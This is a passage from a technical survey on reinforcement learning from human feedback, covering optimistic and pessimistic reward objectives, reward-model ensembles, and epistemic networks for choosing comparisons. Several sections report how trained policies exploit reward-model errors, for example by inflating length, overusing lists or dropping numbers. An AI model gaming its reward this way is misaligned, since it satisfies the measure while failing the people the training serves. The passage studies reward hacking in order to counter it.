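The online version favors rewards under which a policy could do well, and the offline version favors rewards under which even the best policy does poorly. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that this isn't obviously computationally efficient, because computing J⋆(r) requires optimizing a policy for r.

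The identity behind DPO removes that inner optimization. For the best policy π_r under reward r, the prompt-dependent term V(x) in that identity averages to J⋆(r) over prompts. If we fix the free constant so that a chosen set of responses has average reward zero, then averaging over those responses gives

J⋆(r) = −β · E[log(π_r(y | x)/π_ref(y | x))].

Optimism therefore lowers the log-probability of the chosen responses, as XPO does. Pessimism raises it, as supervised fine-tuning does, and *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) uses this equivalence to justify adding a supervised loss to DPO.

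The pessimistic loss is closely related to FREEHAND, which finds the policy with the best worst case over the plausible rewards. The loss instead selects the plausible reward whose best policy scores lowest, and uses that policy. With linear rewards and a KL penalty, the two approaches give the same policy if they use the same confidence set and reference term, because the set is convex and each reward has a unique best policy. With neural network rewards, the set usually isn't convex, so the policies can differ.

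For linear rewards, pessimism is also easier to optimize than optimism. Pessimism adds the supervised loss to the DPO loss, and because the supervised loss is convex in the weights, every local minimum is still global. Optimism subtracts the supervised loss, which can create poor local minima. With a transformer, neither objective is convex in the weights, but the theorems still require an exact optimum.

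### Greedy sampling

The simplest option is to use the fitted reward as it is. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* shows that under a KL penalty this can work offline as well as online. With M candidate rewards between 0 and 1 and comparisons between responses from the reference policy, a penalized shortfall of ε requires at most about

6η · e^(2η+1) · log(M/δ)/ε

comparisons, where 1/η is the weight of the penalty. For M = 1,000, ε = 0.1 and δ = 5%, that is about 12,000 comparisons at η = 1 and about 8 trillion at η = 10.

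A strong penalty also makes the policy easy to sample. We can draw a response y from the reference policy, accept it with probability exp(η(r(x, y) − 1)), and otherwise try again. This takes at most e^η draws on average. That bound is less than 3 at η = 1 but about 490 million at η = 20.

The same method works for preferences that no reward function can explain, such as cyclic ones. The algorithm then has to compute the equilibrium of a game between two policies in each round, which is harder than applying a formula. In simulations with six actions and η = 1, greedy sampling had slightly higher regret than the optimistic methods.

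Kang (2026) proves a stronger result in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, but for a different measure of regret, which counts only the loss from choosing the response the fitted reward ranks highest. Under this measure, total expected regret stays below a constant over any number of online rounds, and offline regret shrinks exponentially with the number of comparisons.

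The theorem assumes that, under every reward in the class, the best response to each prompt beats all others by at least a fixed margin. This severely restricts neural networks. If two weight settings favor different responses, gradually changing one into the other must produce a tie along the way. The class therefore can't include all weight settings within some range unless they all agree on the best response, which would leave nothing to learn. Training would have to exclude every setting with a near-tie, which ordinary training doesn't do. Searching all possible texts for the best response is also hard.

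### What the base model must already know

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure computation by the number of responses an algorithm draws. They study policies of the form

π_θ(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(θ · φ(x, y)/β),

where φ(x, y) is a vector of d features. A weak sampling oracle draws responses only from the base model π_ref, while a strong one draws from π_θ for any θ the learner chooses. Each draw also reveals the response's features. The learner sees numerical rewards, though the main algorithm extends to comparisons.

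Let C_cov be the largest ratio between the probability that the best KL-penalized policy gives a response and the probability that the base model gives it. Here C_cov describes one policy, unlike the coverability of a whole class. Foster and colleagues prove that, on some problem with a single prompt, every algorithm must either ask for the rewards of at least one-eighth of all possible responses or make a number of draws of order

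min{ e^(β²d/2), e^(1/(2β)), C_cov }.

If d is at least 1/β³, the first term is no smaller than the second, and the bound becomes min{e^(1/(2β)), C_cov}. This bound holds even with the strong oracle. XPO needs only about d²/ε² comparisons in this setting, however poor the base model's coverage. Good coverage is therefore necessary for fast computation but not for learning from few comparisons.

In the hard problem, one hidden response has a high reward and a low probability under the base model. Sampling from π_θ is unlikely to produce this response unless θ points almost exactly in the right direction. The learner can search over directions, which takes a number of attempts exponential in d, or sample from the base model until the hidden response appears, which takes about C_cov draws.

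For a fixed number of features, the lower bound is modest. With d = 4,096, it is largest at β = 1/16, where the exponential terms equal e^8, or about 3,000 draws. A smaller β makes e^(β²d/2) smaller, so the theorem proves exponential growth in 1/β only if the number of features also grows.

Foster and colleagues' algorithm, SpannerSampling, matches the dependence on C_cov using only the weak oracle:

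1. Draw many pairs of responses from the base model, but ask for rewards only when a pair's feature difference lies in a direction that earlier pairs haven't covered.
2. Fit a linear reward to all the data by least squares.
3. Draw one response from the base model and another from a policy that favors high fitted rewards. Ignore the fitted reward difference wherever the pairs from step 1 leave it too uncertain.
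4. Ask for both rewards, add them to the data and return to step 2.

The number of questions in step 1 stays bounded no matter how many pairs the learner draws, so extra computation can replace human feedback. Ignoring uncertain differences in step 3 keeps the policy close enough to the base model that rejection sampling needs only about C_cov draws. Without this rule, an inaccurate θ could require far more draws.

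The other factors in the theorem's bounds are large. With constants and logarithms set to 1, rewards between 0 and 1, and β = ε = 0.1, the bounds are 10,000 reward questions and 10^10 · C_cov draws for ten features, and 1.7 billion questions and about 3 × 10^20 · C_cov draws for 4,096 features. The algorithm also needs C_cov as an input, which a developer wouldn't normally know.

A second theorem concerns algorithms that explore only by sampling from some π_θ. These include online DPO, XPO and any other method that trains the exploring policy by minimizing a loss over the policies π_θ. Foster and colleagues prove that no such algorithm can both use only polynomially many rewards and run in polynomial time, even if the running time is allowed to be polynomial in e^(1/β). The result depends on the randomized Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption that certain logic problems take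 exponential time even for algorithms that use randomness.

The proof encodes the clauses of a logical formula as responses and a good solution as the hidden reward weights. Almost every π_θ then produces a useless response unless θ already satisfies many of the clauses. SpannerSampling avoids this problem because its sampling rule in step 3 is not one of the policies π_θ.

Exploring token by token can reduce the computation required. If the best policy makes each of 200 tokens twice as likely as the base model does, C_cov is 2^200, or about 10^60, but the largest ratio for any one token is 2. Foster and colleagues give an algorithm whose computation is polynomial in the per-token ratio. It requires the best policy to have the linear form above at every token, which doesn't follow from a linear reward for the whole response. They leave efficient exploration with nonlinear policies as an open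 problem.

### Exact optimization and gradient training

With a linear head on a frozen backbone, a computer can solve least squares exactly and maximum likelihood to high precision. When training changes all the weights of a transformer, stochastic gradient descent stops when the training budget runs out, and nobody can tell how far the final loss is from the minimum.

The logarithmic regret bound for greedy sampling relies on the squared error after t comparisons shrinking roughly like 1/t. If the average training loss stays 0.001 above its minimum, that excess adds a constant amount to the error bound in every round, so the regret bound grows in proportion to T. To keep the added error comparable to the error from choosing among 1,000 candidates, the average loss after 100,000 comparisons would have to be within about 0.0001 of its minimum.

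Training for longer doesn't necessarily help. In Huang and colleagues' summarization experiments, extra passes over the data sharply lowered DPO's win rate. Stopping early can prevent a large network from fitting noise in the labels, but the result is no longer the maximum-likelihood reward that the theorems describe. A theorem for trained transformers would have to describe which weights gradient descent reaches from the pretrained weights, and how accurate the resulting rewards are on the responses the next policy produces.

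## Reward-model ensembles as cautious reward estimates

A developer can train the reward model several times and compare the results to find out which rewards gradient descent reaches. The trained models form a reward-model ensemble. The planner uses their average score for a response when the scores are similar, and a lower estimate when they vary widely. The ensemble thus replaces the likelihood confidence set, and the planner computes an estimate from a few scores instead of searching for the least favorable reward.

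### Two responses and three models

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways of combining reward models' scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance. Suppose three models score two responses to the same prompt, and λ = 0.5.

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 · variance |
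|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| B | 3.0 | 2.0 | −0.8 | 1.4 | −0.8 | 0.1 |

B has the higher mean, but A is higher on both cautious scores. Choosing A avoids a mistake if models 1 and 2 failed to penalize an invented citation in B, but gives up the better response if model 3 is wrong instead.

The cautious scores also depend on the free constant in each model's reward. If we add 2 to both of model 3's scores, its predicted preferences stay the same, but the minimum becomes 1.0 for A and 1.2 for B, so B now ranks higher. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each comparison toward zero.

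Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula,

−b · log( average over models of e^(−r/b) ).

The cautious estimate is the smallest value, over all ways of weighting the models, of the weighted average score plus b times the KL divergence of the weights from equal weights. A very large b gives the mean score, and a b near zero gives the minimum. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the estimate equals their mean minus their variance divided by 2b.

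Hahami and colleagues suggest setting b to the weight of the policy's KL penalty. For response B and b = 0.1, the variance version gives −11.5, although no model scores B below −0.8. The exact formula gives −0.7. A small ensemble also estimates the variance poorly. If scores are normally distributed, the typical relative error with K models is √(2/(K − 1)), or 71% for five models.

### What differs between the members

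The resources an ensemble needs and the diversity of its members depend on which parts of the models differ between members. The table's figures are based on five members, a transformer with 7 billion parameters and 4,096 output features, and rank-16 adapters with 8.4 million weights each.

| What varies | Parameters to store | What the members share |
|---|---|---|
| Final head | 7 billion + 20,000 | All features |
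| Adapter and head | 7 billion + 42 million | The backbone under the adapters |
| Fine-tuning seed | 35 billion | The pretrained starting weights |
| Pretraining seed | 35 billion, after five pretraining runs | Architecture and sources of data |

Developers can add variety by training each member on a different random sample of the comparisons.

Members with a shared backbone can also share its errors. If two responses have identical features, each linear head gives both the same score. So if the features don't reflect an invented citation, no head can penalize it, and the heads won't disagree about it. Adapters and full fine-tuning can change the features, but every member starts from the same ones and may still fail to detect the same errors.

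In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama and found that reward models can retain value biases from their pretrained models. For the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", a Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest, while a Llama-based model from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, scored variants of "Freedom" highest. Christian and colleagues found similar differences when they trained their own reward models with identical data and settings, and they traced these differences to the pretrained models. An ensemble built only on Gemma would probably inherit Gemma's bias.

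*RewardBench 2* (2025) reports a related bias, in which reward models rank responses from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models do. If a policy and all the members of an ensemble come from the same base model, the members may all overrate the policy's responses.

Using different backbones in an ensemble doesn't remove errors that come from the comparison data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examines four reward models trained on the same dataset and finds that models can turn weak patterns in such data into much stronger preferences.

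### Calibration and disagreement

In an early test on language models, Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, asked whether disagreement among ensemble members shows where a reward model is wrong. They started from language models with 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They gave each ensemble member a new random output layer and trained all its weights on a random half of the comparisons, which came from people judging summaries of Reddit posts.

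The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated. When the average prediction was a 70% chance that people would prefer one summary, they preferred that summary about 70% of the time.

However, calibration alone isn't enough to determine when a planner should be cautious, because a prediction of 50% can mean either that people are evenly divided or that the model lacks data. To separate the two, Gleave and Irving trained an "oracle" model on all the human labels and treated its probabilities as the truth. They then trained ensembles on labels drawn from the oracle and checked whether members disagreed most on the comparisons where the ensemble's prediction was furthest from the oracle's.

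The rank correlation between disagreement and error was only 0.25 with three ensemble members and 0.36 with 42. Even with 42 members, disagreement accounted for just 13% of the variation in error. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model.

### Over-optimization against a gold reward

Coste and colleagues tested whether ensembles prevent over-optimization, where a policy's learned reward keeps rising while its true reward falls. In place of people, they used a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model to label the comparisons that trained smaller reward models, and then to score the optimized responses. Each ensemble had five members that differed in the initial weights of the output head and the order of the data. In one version, they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators.

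With noisy labels and 44-million-parameter reward models, selecting the best of up to 12,500 responses led to over-optimization under the mean but not under the two cautious rules. All three rules ended with gold scores up to about 75% higher than the average for single models. The gain looks smaller as a win rate, with the ensembles' choices beating those of single models on only about 58% of prompts.

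Caution mattered more when PPO trained the policy. With 1.3-billion-parameter reward models, the variance-penalized policy beat the single-model policies 63% of the time, and the policy trained on the mean beat them 56% of the time. With 44-million-parameter models, the cautious rules reduced over-optimization, and adding a KL penalty of weight 0.01 eliminated it. A single model needed a weight of 0.2 to eliminate it, and that weight substantially lowered the gold score.

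The spread of the ensemble members' scores helps explain the difference. With noisy labels, the variance among members rose to about 2.5 times its initial level when the policy was trained to maximize the mean score, but by only 20% when the objective also penalized variance. Maximizing the mean alone had evidently moved the policy toward responses that only some members overrated.

Validation loss didn't predict which single reward models were safe to optimize. The one with the highest loss avoided over-optimization, while some with lower losses did not.

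This setup favors ensembles because the only errors in the labels are random. Human labels can also contain systematic errors, which every ensemble member may learn.

### Pretraining seeds and shared errors

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and also varied the pretraining. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each one five times. This gave 25 reward models per task and size.

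The largest reward models had similar accuracy on held-out comparisons of summaries, averaging 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, but they often disagreed when picking the best of 64 summaries. Two models chose the same summary for 43% of prompts if they shared a pretraining seed and for 26% if they did not.

A fine-tuning ensemble, whose members share the same pretraining, can detect only part of a member's error. When a model chose its top-scoring summary out of 64, it scored that summary on average 0.25 higher than models with the same pretraining did, and 0.53 higher than models with different pretraining.

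Ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds also gave better results. Summaries selected by their mean reward beat the starting policy's on 90.0% of prompts, as judged by a larger reward model, compared with 87.3% for ensembles with different fine-tuning seeds and 85.3% for single models. Selecting by the pretraining ensemble's minimum reward gave 88.3%, so the more cautious estimate did not improve on the mean here.

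The differences were larger for policies trained with reinforcement learning against the smallest reward models. The table gives the larger model's scores for a dialogue assistant, using the mean for both ensembles.

| Weight of the KL penalty | Single model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

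With a weak penalty, all three policies got worse, though the pretraining ensemble's policy declined far less than the others. The larger model learned from the same preference data, so it may also have missed errors that the ensembles shared.

Eisenstein and colleagues found several such errors. About 8% of the assistant responses in the preference data were lists, but after training against the pretraining ensemble, roughly half of the policy's responses were. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original post. In a task that rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Policies trained against individual members changed in the same ways, so combining the members did not prevent these changes.

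A small example shows why the minimum can fail here. Suppose people slightly prefer longer summaries within the range of the data, and three models learn to add 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12 points for every ten extra words. The minimum still rises by 0.08 points per ten words, however long the summary becomes. With λ = 0.5, the variance penalty eventually grows faster than the mean reward, but only after 3,750 extra words. All three models reward extra length, and the data don't show where longer summaries stop being better.

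A penalty can also be based on how far a response is from known responses. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalizes responses whose features are unusual for the fine-tuned model that training starts from. This penalty can grow even when every ensemble member would agree, provided the features reflect what has changed. It also discourages good responses that are unusual.

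### Cheaper ensembles

Few developers can afford to pretrain a large model five times. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared three-member ensembles built from separate models, separate heads or separate adapters, using a 7-billion-parameter Llama model.

All the ensembles produced better responses than a single reward model, according to GPT-4. In selecting the best of 50 to 200 responses, adapters did as well as separate models, and both did better than heads. For PPO, loading several full reward models took too much memory. Adapters scored 4.35 on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, and heads scored 4.20, but the standard errors were about 0.1, so the difference could be noise. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean did no better than using the mean alone.

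Adapters alone performed poorly because the pretrained transformer had never learned to predict rewards. Zhang and colleagues therefore first trained the whole transformer, with all heads attached, on one preference dataset, and trained the adapters on another. All ensemble members kept any errors the first stage introduced.

*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) argues that even adapter ensembles require too many computing resources, and estimates uncertainty from a single reward model instead.

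### Correlated errors in recent studies

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much shared errors limit an ensemble. If each of J models has error variance σ² and the average correlation between two models' errors is ρ, the error of their mean has variance

σ² · [ρ + (1 − ρ)/J].

With an error correlation of ρ = 0.5, five models reduce the typical error by 23%, and even infinitely many reduce it by only 29%. The expected disagreement between models is proportional to 1 − ρ, so an ensemble appears more certain when its models' errors are more strongly correlated.

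No calculation on the scores alone can detect an error that all the models share. Suppose every model scores long answers one point too high. The scores would be the same if long answers really were one point better and the models made no such error. We need outside evidence about quality to tell these cases apart.

Afrin and Shihab tested five learned evaluators on answers to school mathematics problems. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and at least one was correct on about 37% of the 120 test problems. Selecting answers by the mean score of all five evaluators gave a correct answer on 10.0% of problems, about 3 percentage points more than single evaluators did on average. Selecting by the minimum score gave one more correct answer than the mean, a difference well within the margin of error.

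The paper also proves a bound on the error after such a search. The bound requires two measures of quality with unrelated errors. In this experiment, it was vacuous in all 855 cases computed from 80 pairs of answers. The paper estimates that a useful bound would need about 100,000 pairs.

Using models from different companies doesn't remove the correlation between their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to judge how pairs of sentences relate. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which makes nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The judges were prompted language models, not trained reward models, but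 a test on preference comparisons gave a similar figure of 2.0 independent votes.

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report that keeping a policy closer to its reference model at first can make later reward hacking worse. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy against the mean of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models. Disagreement among the reward models and the paper's measure of hacking both increased with the strength of the initial constraint. But they compared only three settings, and three results fall in a predicted order by chance one time in six. The paper also describes the gap between learned and true reward as mostly negative, but by its own definition hacking should make that gap positive.

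Results are more favorable in simpler environments. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces rewards when ensemble members disagree or human ratings vary, and reports 93.6% fewer cases of reward hacking in grid-world tasks.

### Ensembles compared with confidence sets

If its assumptions hold, a likelihood confidence set contains the true reward with a stated probability, and the proof for FREEHAND depends on this. An ensemble is a finite sample of trained networks, and the true reward is almost certainly not among them. Coste and colleagues point out that taking the minimum estimate across the ensemble still prevents over-optimization if at least one member doesn't overestimate the response's reward.

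Search makes that condition hard to meet, even when errors are independent, because optimization favors responses that every member overrates. Suppose each of five members has a 50% chance of overrating any given bad response. The chance that all five overrate it is 1 in 32, so among 100 bad responses there is a 96% chance that all five overrate at least one.

FREEHAND finds the single reward function that is least favorable to a policy as a whole, while an ensemble usually takes the lowest score for each response separately. For example, suppose a policy gives two responses equally often, one model scores them 1 and 0, and another scores them 0 and 1. The policy's average reward is 0.5 under either model, but the average of the separate minima is 0. An ensemble can therefore be too cautious in some cases and still miss errors its models share in others.

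The case for ensembles is that the formal alternative is impractical for a transformer. The confidence set for a fully trained network excludes almost no rewards, and planning against its worst member is computationally hard. An ensemble includes only rewards that training finds, and using it takes a few scores per response. For a developer who would otherwise optimize a single reward model, the other members show how much its scores depend on the random seed. The experiments with gold rewards and pretraining seeds suggest that removing the error that depends on the seed is worthwhile.

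To measure the remaining errors, the developer needs new human comparisons between the optimized policy's responses and the starting policy's. Like a held-out accuracy test, this method works no matter which errors the reward models share.

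## Epistemic neural networks for choosing comparisons

Disagreement among reward models can also help a developer decide which comparisons to collect. A cautious planner avoids responses that the models score very differently, but a learner that can still collect comparisons should show those responses to people, because their answers will rule out some of the models. An epistemic neural network produces this kind of disagreement within a single model.

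### The epistemic index

An ordinary reward model gives each response one score. An epistemic neural network has an extra input z, called the epistemic index, which we draw at random from a fixed distribution. Its score r(x, y, z) can change with z. Osband, Wen and colleagues introduced this in *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) as a common format for many methods of estimating uncertainty. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) writes an ensemble of K networks in this format by making z a random whole number from 1 to K that determines which network computes the score.

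The index z helps distinguish two reasons for predicting 50%. Suppose we ask two people to compare responses A and B. If people are evenly divided, the first answer gives no information about the second, and each of the four possible combinations of answers has a probability of 25%. If everyone agrees but the model has too little data to predict which response they prefer, there is a 50% probability that both choose A and a 50% probability that both choose B. An ordinary network predicts 50% in either case. An epistemic network can represent divided opinion by predicting 50% for every z, and missing data by predicting nearly 100% for half the values of z and nearly 0% for the others.

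Osband and colleagues prove that predicting single answers accurately does not guarantee good decisions. In one of their decision problems, a network with a small error on single answers chooses no better than at random. They also prove that a network that accurately predicts combinations of answers makes nearly optimal choices in any decision problem, but they don't show that training produces such a network.

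### Fixed priors and trainable networks

If ensemble members learn from the same data, they may also come to agree about responses unlike any in the data. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, counter this by giving each member k a prior network p_k, whose random weights never change. The member's score is

r(x, y, k) = f_k(x, y) + p_k(x, y),

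where f_k is a trainable network. Training adjusts f_k until the sum fits the data.

For example, suppose comparisons show that response A is better than a reference response by 1.0. One prior network outputs a difference of 0.7 and another outputs −0.4. The trainable networks learn to add 0.3 and 1.4, so both members predict 1.0. For a very different response B, the two priors might output −0.9 and 0.8. No comparison has trained f₁ and f₂ to correct these values, so the members' predictions for B will probably still differ. The difference shrinks once people have compared B with other responses.

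For linear models with Gaussian noise, this method is exact if we also add random noise to each member's training labels and penalize the size of f_k by the right amount. Each trained member is then a sample from the Bayesian posterior, the distribution of rewards that remain plausible after seeing the data. Neural networks have no such guarantee.

The label noise matters even in the linear case. Suppose we measure one unknown number 99 times, and the prior and the measurement errors both have variance 1. The correct posterior standard deviation is 0.1. If the members have different priors but identical labels, the standard deviation of their estimates is only 0.01, which understates the uncertainty by a factor of ten.

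### One round of selection

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, add such an ensemble to a reward model with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma backbone. A main head gives the score for z = 0. For z from 1 to 100, the model adds the outputs of the z-th prior network and the z-th trainable network, called a differential network. These networks all take the backbone's final embedding as input and make up only a small share of the model's parameters.

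Each round has the following steps:

1. Take 64 new prompts and sample 16 responses to each from the current policy.
2. For each of the 120 possible pairs of responses to a prompt, compute the preference probability σ(r(x, y, z) − r(x, y′, z)) for z from 1 to 100.
3. Ask for a comparison of the pair whose probability has the largest variance across z.
4. Update the backbone and main head on the 64 answers. Then freeze the backbone and update each differential network on the same answers.
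5. Update the policy to favor responses that the reward model scores highly.

Suppose three members all predict 50% for one pair, but predict 10%, 50% and 90% for another. The average is 50% for both pairs, but the variance is zero for the first and about 0.11 for the second, so the algorithm asks about the second. It also avoids questions with predictable answers. If the members estimate a reward gap as 6, 7.5 and 9, they disagree considerably about the reward, but all predict the same preference with probability above 99.7%.

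By Pinsker's inequality, the expected information that an answer gives about z, measured in nats, is at least twice the variance. The free constant in each member's reward doesn't affect the rule, because the rule uses preference probabilities.

Asghari and colleagues illustrate the rule with a prompt that asks whether a comment about water-rich foods is positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral."

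PbOP, the optimistic algorithm of Chen and colleagues, also selects the most uncertain pair to compare, but only after discarding policies that another policy clearly beats. The variance rule has no such filter, so it can waste comparisons on two bad responses.

The heads may also be too confident, because they all train on the same answers and the paper doesn't mention adding noise to the labels. This matters less for choosing questions than for building a confidence set, because choosing questions only requires the heads to disagree more about poorly tested pairs than about well-tested ones. The shared backbone is a more serious limitation, because the heads can't disagree about anything the embedding misses.

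### Early results with a fixed language model

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) tested a simpler version. The language model, Gemini Nano, stayed fixed, and the reward model consisted of ten small heads on its frozen embedding. A separate reward model with a larger Gemini Pro backbone simulated human raters. For each prompt, the learner chose two of 100 responses to compare. To measure performance, the researchers took the response with the highest learned reward among 100 and recorded how often the simulated rater preferred it to an ordinary Gemini Nano response.

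The variance rule, called infomax, did very well at first but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. Double Thompson sampling draws two values of z at random and picks the best response under each, so it concentrates on responses that could be the best. It needed only about a tenth as many queries to match the win rate that random pairs reached after 30,000. It also beat the best method that used a single reward estimate.

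After 40,000 queries, the epistemic network predicted single answers about as well as an ordinary reward model but predicted combinations of answers much better. This suggests that the disagreement among its predictions was informative about what it had yet to learn.

### Separating online training from uncertainty

In their 2026 experiments, Asghari and colleagues used the variance rule again but let the policy change during training. Poor responses become rarer as the policy improves, which may partly make up for the missing filter.

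The experiments compared four algorithms on up to 200,000 prompts, with one comparison per prompt. A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback simulated the choices, using the Bradley–Terry formula.

| Algorithm | Source of the responses | Choice of pair | Policy updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | Starting policy | Random | After collecting all the data |
| Periodic RLHF | Latest policy | Random | Retrained every 25,600 choices |
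| Online RLHF | Current policy | Random two of 16 | Every 64 choices |
| Information-directed exploration | Current policy | Highest variance among 16 | Every 64 choices |

Information-directed exploration used fewer than 20,000 choices to match the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues measured these win rates against the starting policy on 1,000 new prompts.

This tenfold saving includes the benefit of online training, since both periodic and online RLHF also did much better than offline RLHF. Online training depended on what the paper calls an affirmative nudge, a small positive constant added to the policy's training signal. Without it, performance collapsed after some number of batches. Lowering the learning rate prevented the collapse but also hurt the results.

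To isolate the effect of uncertainty, we need to compare information-directed exploration with online RLHF, because they differ mainly in how they choose pairs. The paper plots both curves and reports that information-directed exploration does much better, but it doesn't state how many labels the uncertainty estimates save on their own. Online training also uses more computation per label. For every 64 choices, online RLHF generates 2,048 responses, 16 for each of 128 prompts.

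The thousandfold gain is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fit a curve of the form

win rate after n choices = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b)

to each of the two algorithms, with separate values of a and b. According to these curves, information-directed exploration with a million choices would match offline RLHF with a billion. The offline runs had at most 200,000 choices, so the projection extends their curve by a factor of 5,000.

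The result depends strongly on the ratio of the two exponents b. For the gain to rise from 10 at 20,000 choices to 1,000 at a million, the exponent for information-directed exploration must be about 2.2 times the offline one. With a ratio of 1.5, the gain at a million would be about 70, and with equal exponents it would stay at 10. The formula also assumes that both win rates approach 100%. In the 2024 experiments, every method's win rate appeared to level off, which Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of their reward models.

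Even the measured gain may not carry over fully to human raters. The same simulator supplied the training choices and judged the final responses, so a policy that exploited the simulator's errors would still get a high win rate. The simulated choices also follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and people's choices may not.

### When simpler selection does as well

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested more ways of choosing pairs. They generated responses to about 60,000 prompts with 30 open-weight language models. For the uncertainty-based methods, an epistemic network with 20 heads chose one pair per prompt, and a large Qwen model judged which response was better. They then used the comparisons to train an 8-billion-parameter language model with DPO and, separately, a new reward model.

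The table shows percentage-point gains over the starting model. The DPO column is the average gain across four benchmarks, and the reward-model column is the gain on RewardBench 2.

| How the method chooses a pair | DPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Infomax | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| DRTS: a plausible best response and a plausible worst one | 12.7 | 31.2 |
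| DeltaUCB: the pair with the largest plausible quality gap | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| DeltaQwen: always a 32-billion- and a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Infomax and double Thompson sampling did worse than random selection with DPO. The judge's scores (from 1 to 5) suggest why. Double Thompson sampling usually paired two strong responses, averaging 4.86 for the preferred response and 4.58 for the other, so DPO had little difference to learn from. Infomax tended to select responses from small, erratic models, and even the preferred ones averaged only 3.67. DRTS paired good responses with bad ones, averaging 4.75 and 1.97.

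These results don't necessarily contradict those of Asghari and colleagues, because a pair that is informative for a reward model may be a poor training example for a policy. Their online algorithm collects a human label for one pair, but it also trains the policy on the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 responses, much as DRTS would. DPO trains the policy directly on the labeled pair, so that pair has to be both informative and a good training example.

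In several cases, simpler selection did as well as the methods that use uncertainty:

- DeltaQwen had the largest DPO gain without any labels or uncertainty estimates, because it assumes that the larger model's response is better. It produced a poor reward model, however.
- Infomax's lead over random pairs for reward models is smaller than the 2 points that Melikidze and colleagues require for a significant difference.
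- On a larger set of prompts, from Tulu 3, random pairs improved the reward model by 36.0 points, compared with 34.8 for DRTS and 30.6 for infomax. DeltaUCB did best, with 38.3.
- With SimPO, another method that trains directly on comparisons, random pairs gained 16.6 points and DRTS gained 18.1. In a separate test, changing only the random seed gave a standard deviation of 1.5 points.

The reward-model gains for DRTS and DeltaUCB may also be partly luck. Over five random seeds, they averaged 27.7 and 28.2 points, about the same as the 27.8 for random pairs in the table, although the five-seed runs may have used settings tuned for DPO. The two methods' DPO gains averaged 11.4 and 10.1 points, still far above those from random selection.

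In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a different selection rule also gave no consistent improvement in win rate over random pairs in online DPO, with models of up to 7 billion parameters. The rule picks prompts for which the policy's responses vary most, then pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward. Each cycle took about 20 times as long as with random pairs, but the rule did prevent some severe losses of general ability in the Gemma-2B model. This is not a direct test of epistemic networks, because responses can vary when a prompt has many good answers, even if the model has plenty of data.

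### The regret bound for neural ensemble sampling

None of these papers proves a guarantee for the full algorithm of Asghari and colleagues. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) uses an experimental-design objective to bound the number of labels needed in terms of how difficult the particular preference problem is. It also proposes a simpler greedy method that selects uncertain pairs for labeling.

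The closest theorem for neural ensembles is in Sun, Wang and Xu (2025), in *Provable Anytime Ensemble Sampling Algorithms in Nonlinear Contextual Bandits*. Their algorithm, Neural-ES, keeps m networks that start from the same random weights. Each round has the following steps:

1. Pick one network at random, and choose the option it scores highest.
2. Observe a numerical reward for that option.
3. Add the reward to every network's data, with separate Gaussian noise for each network.
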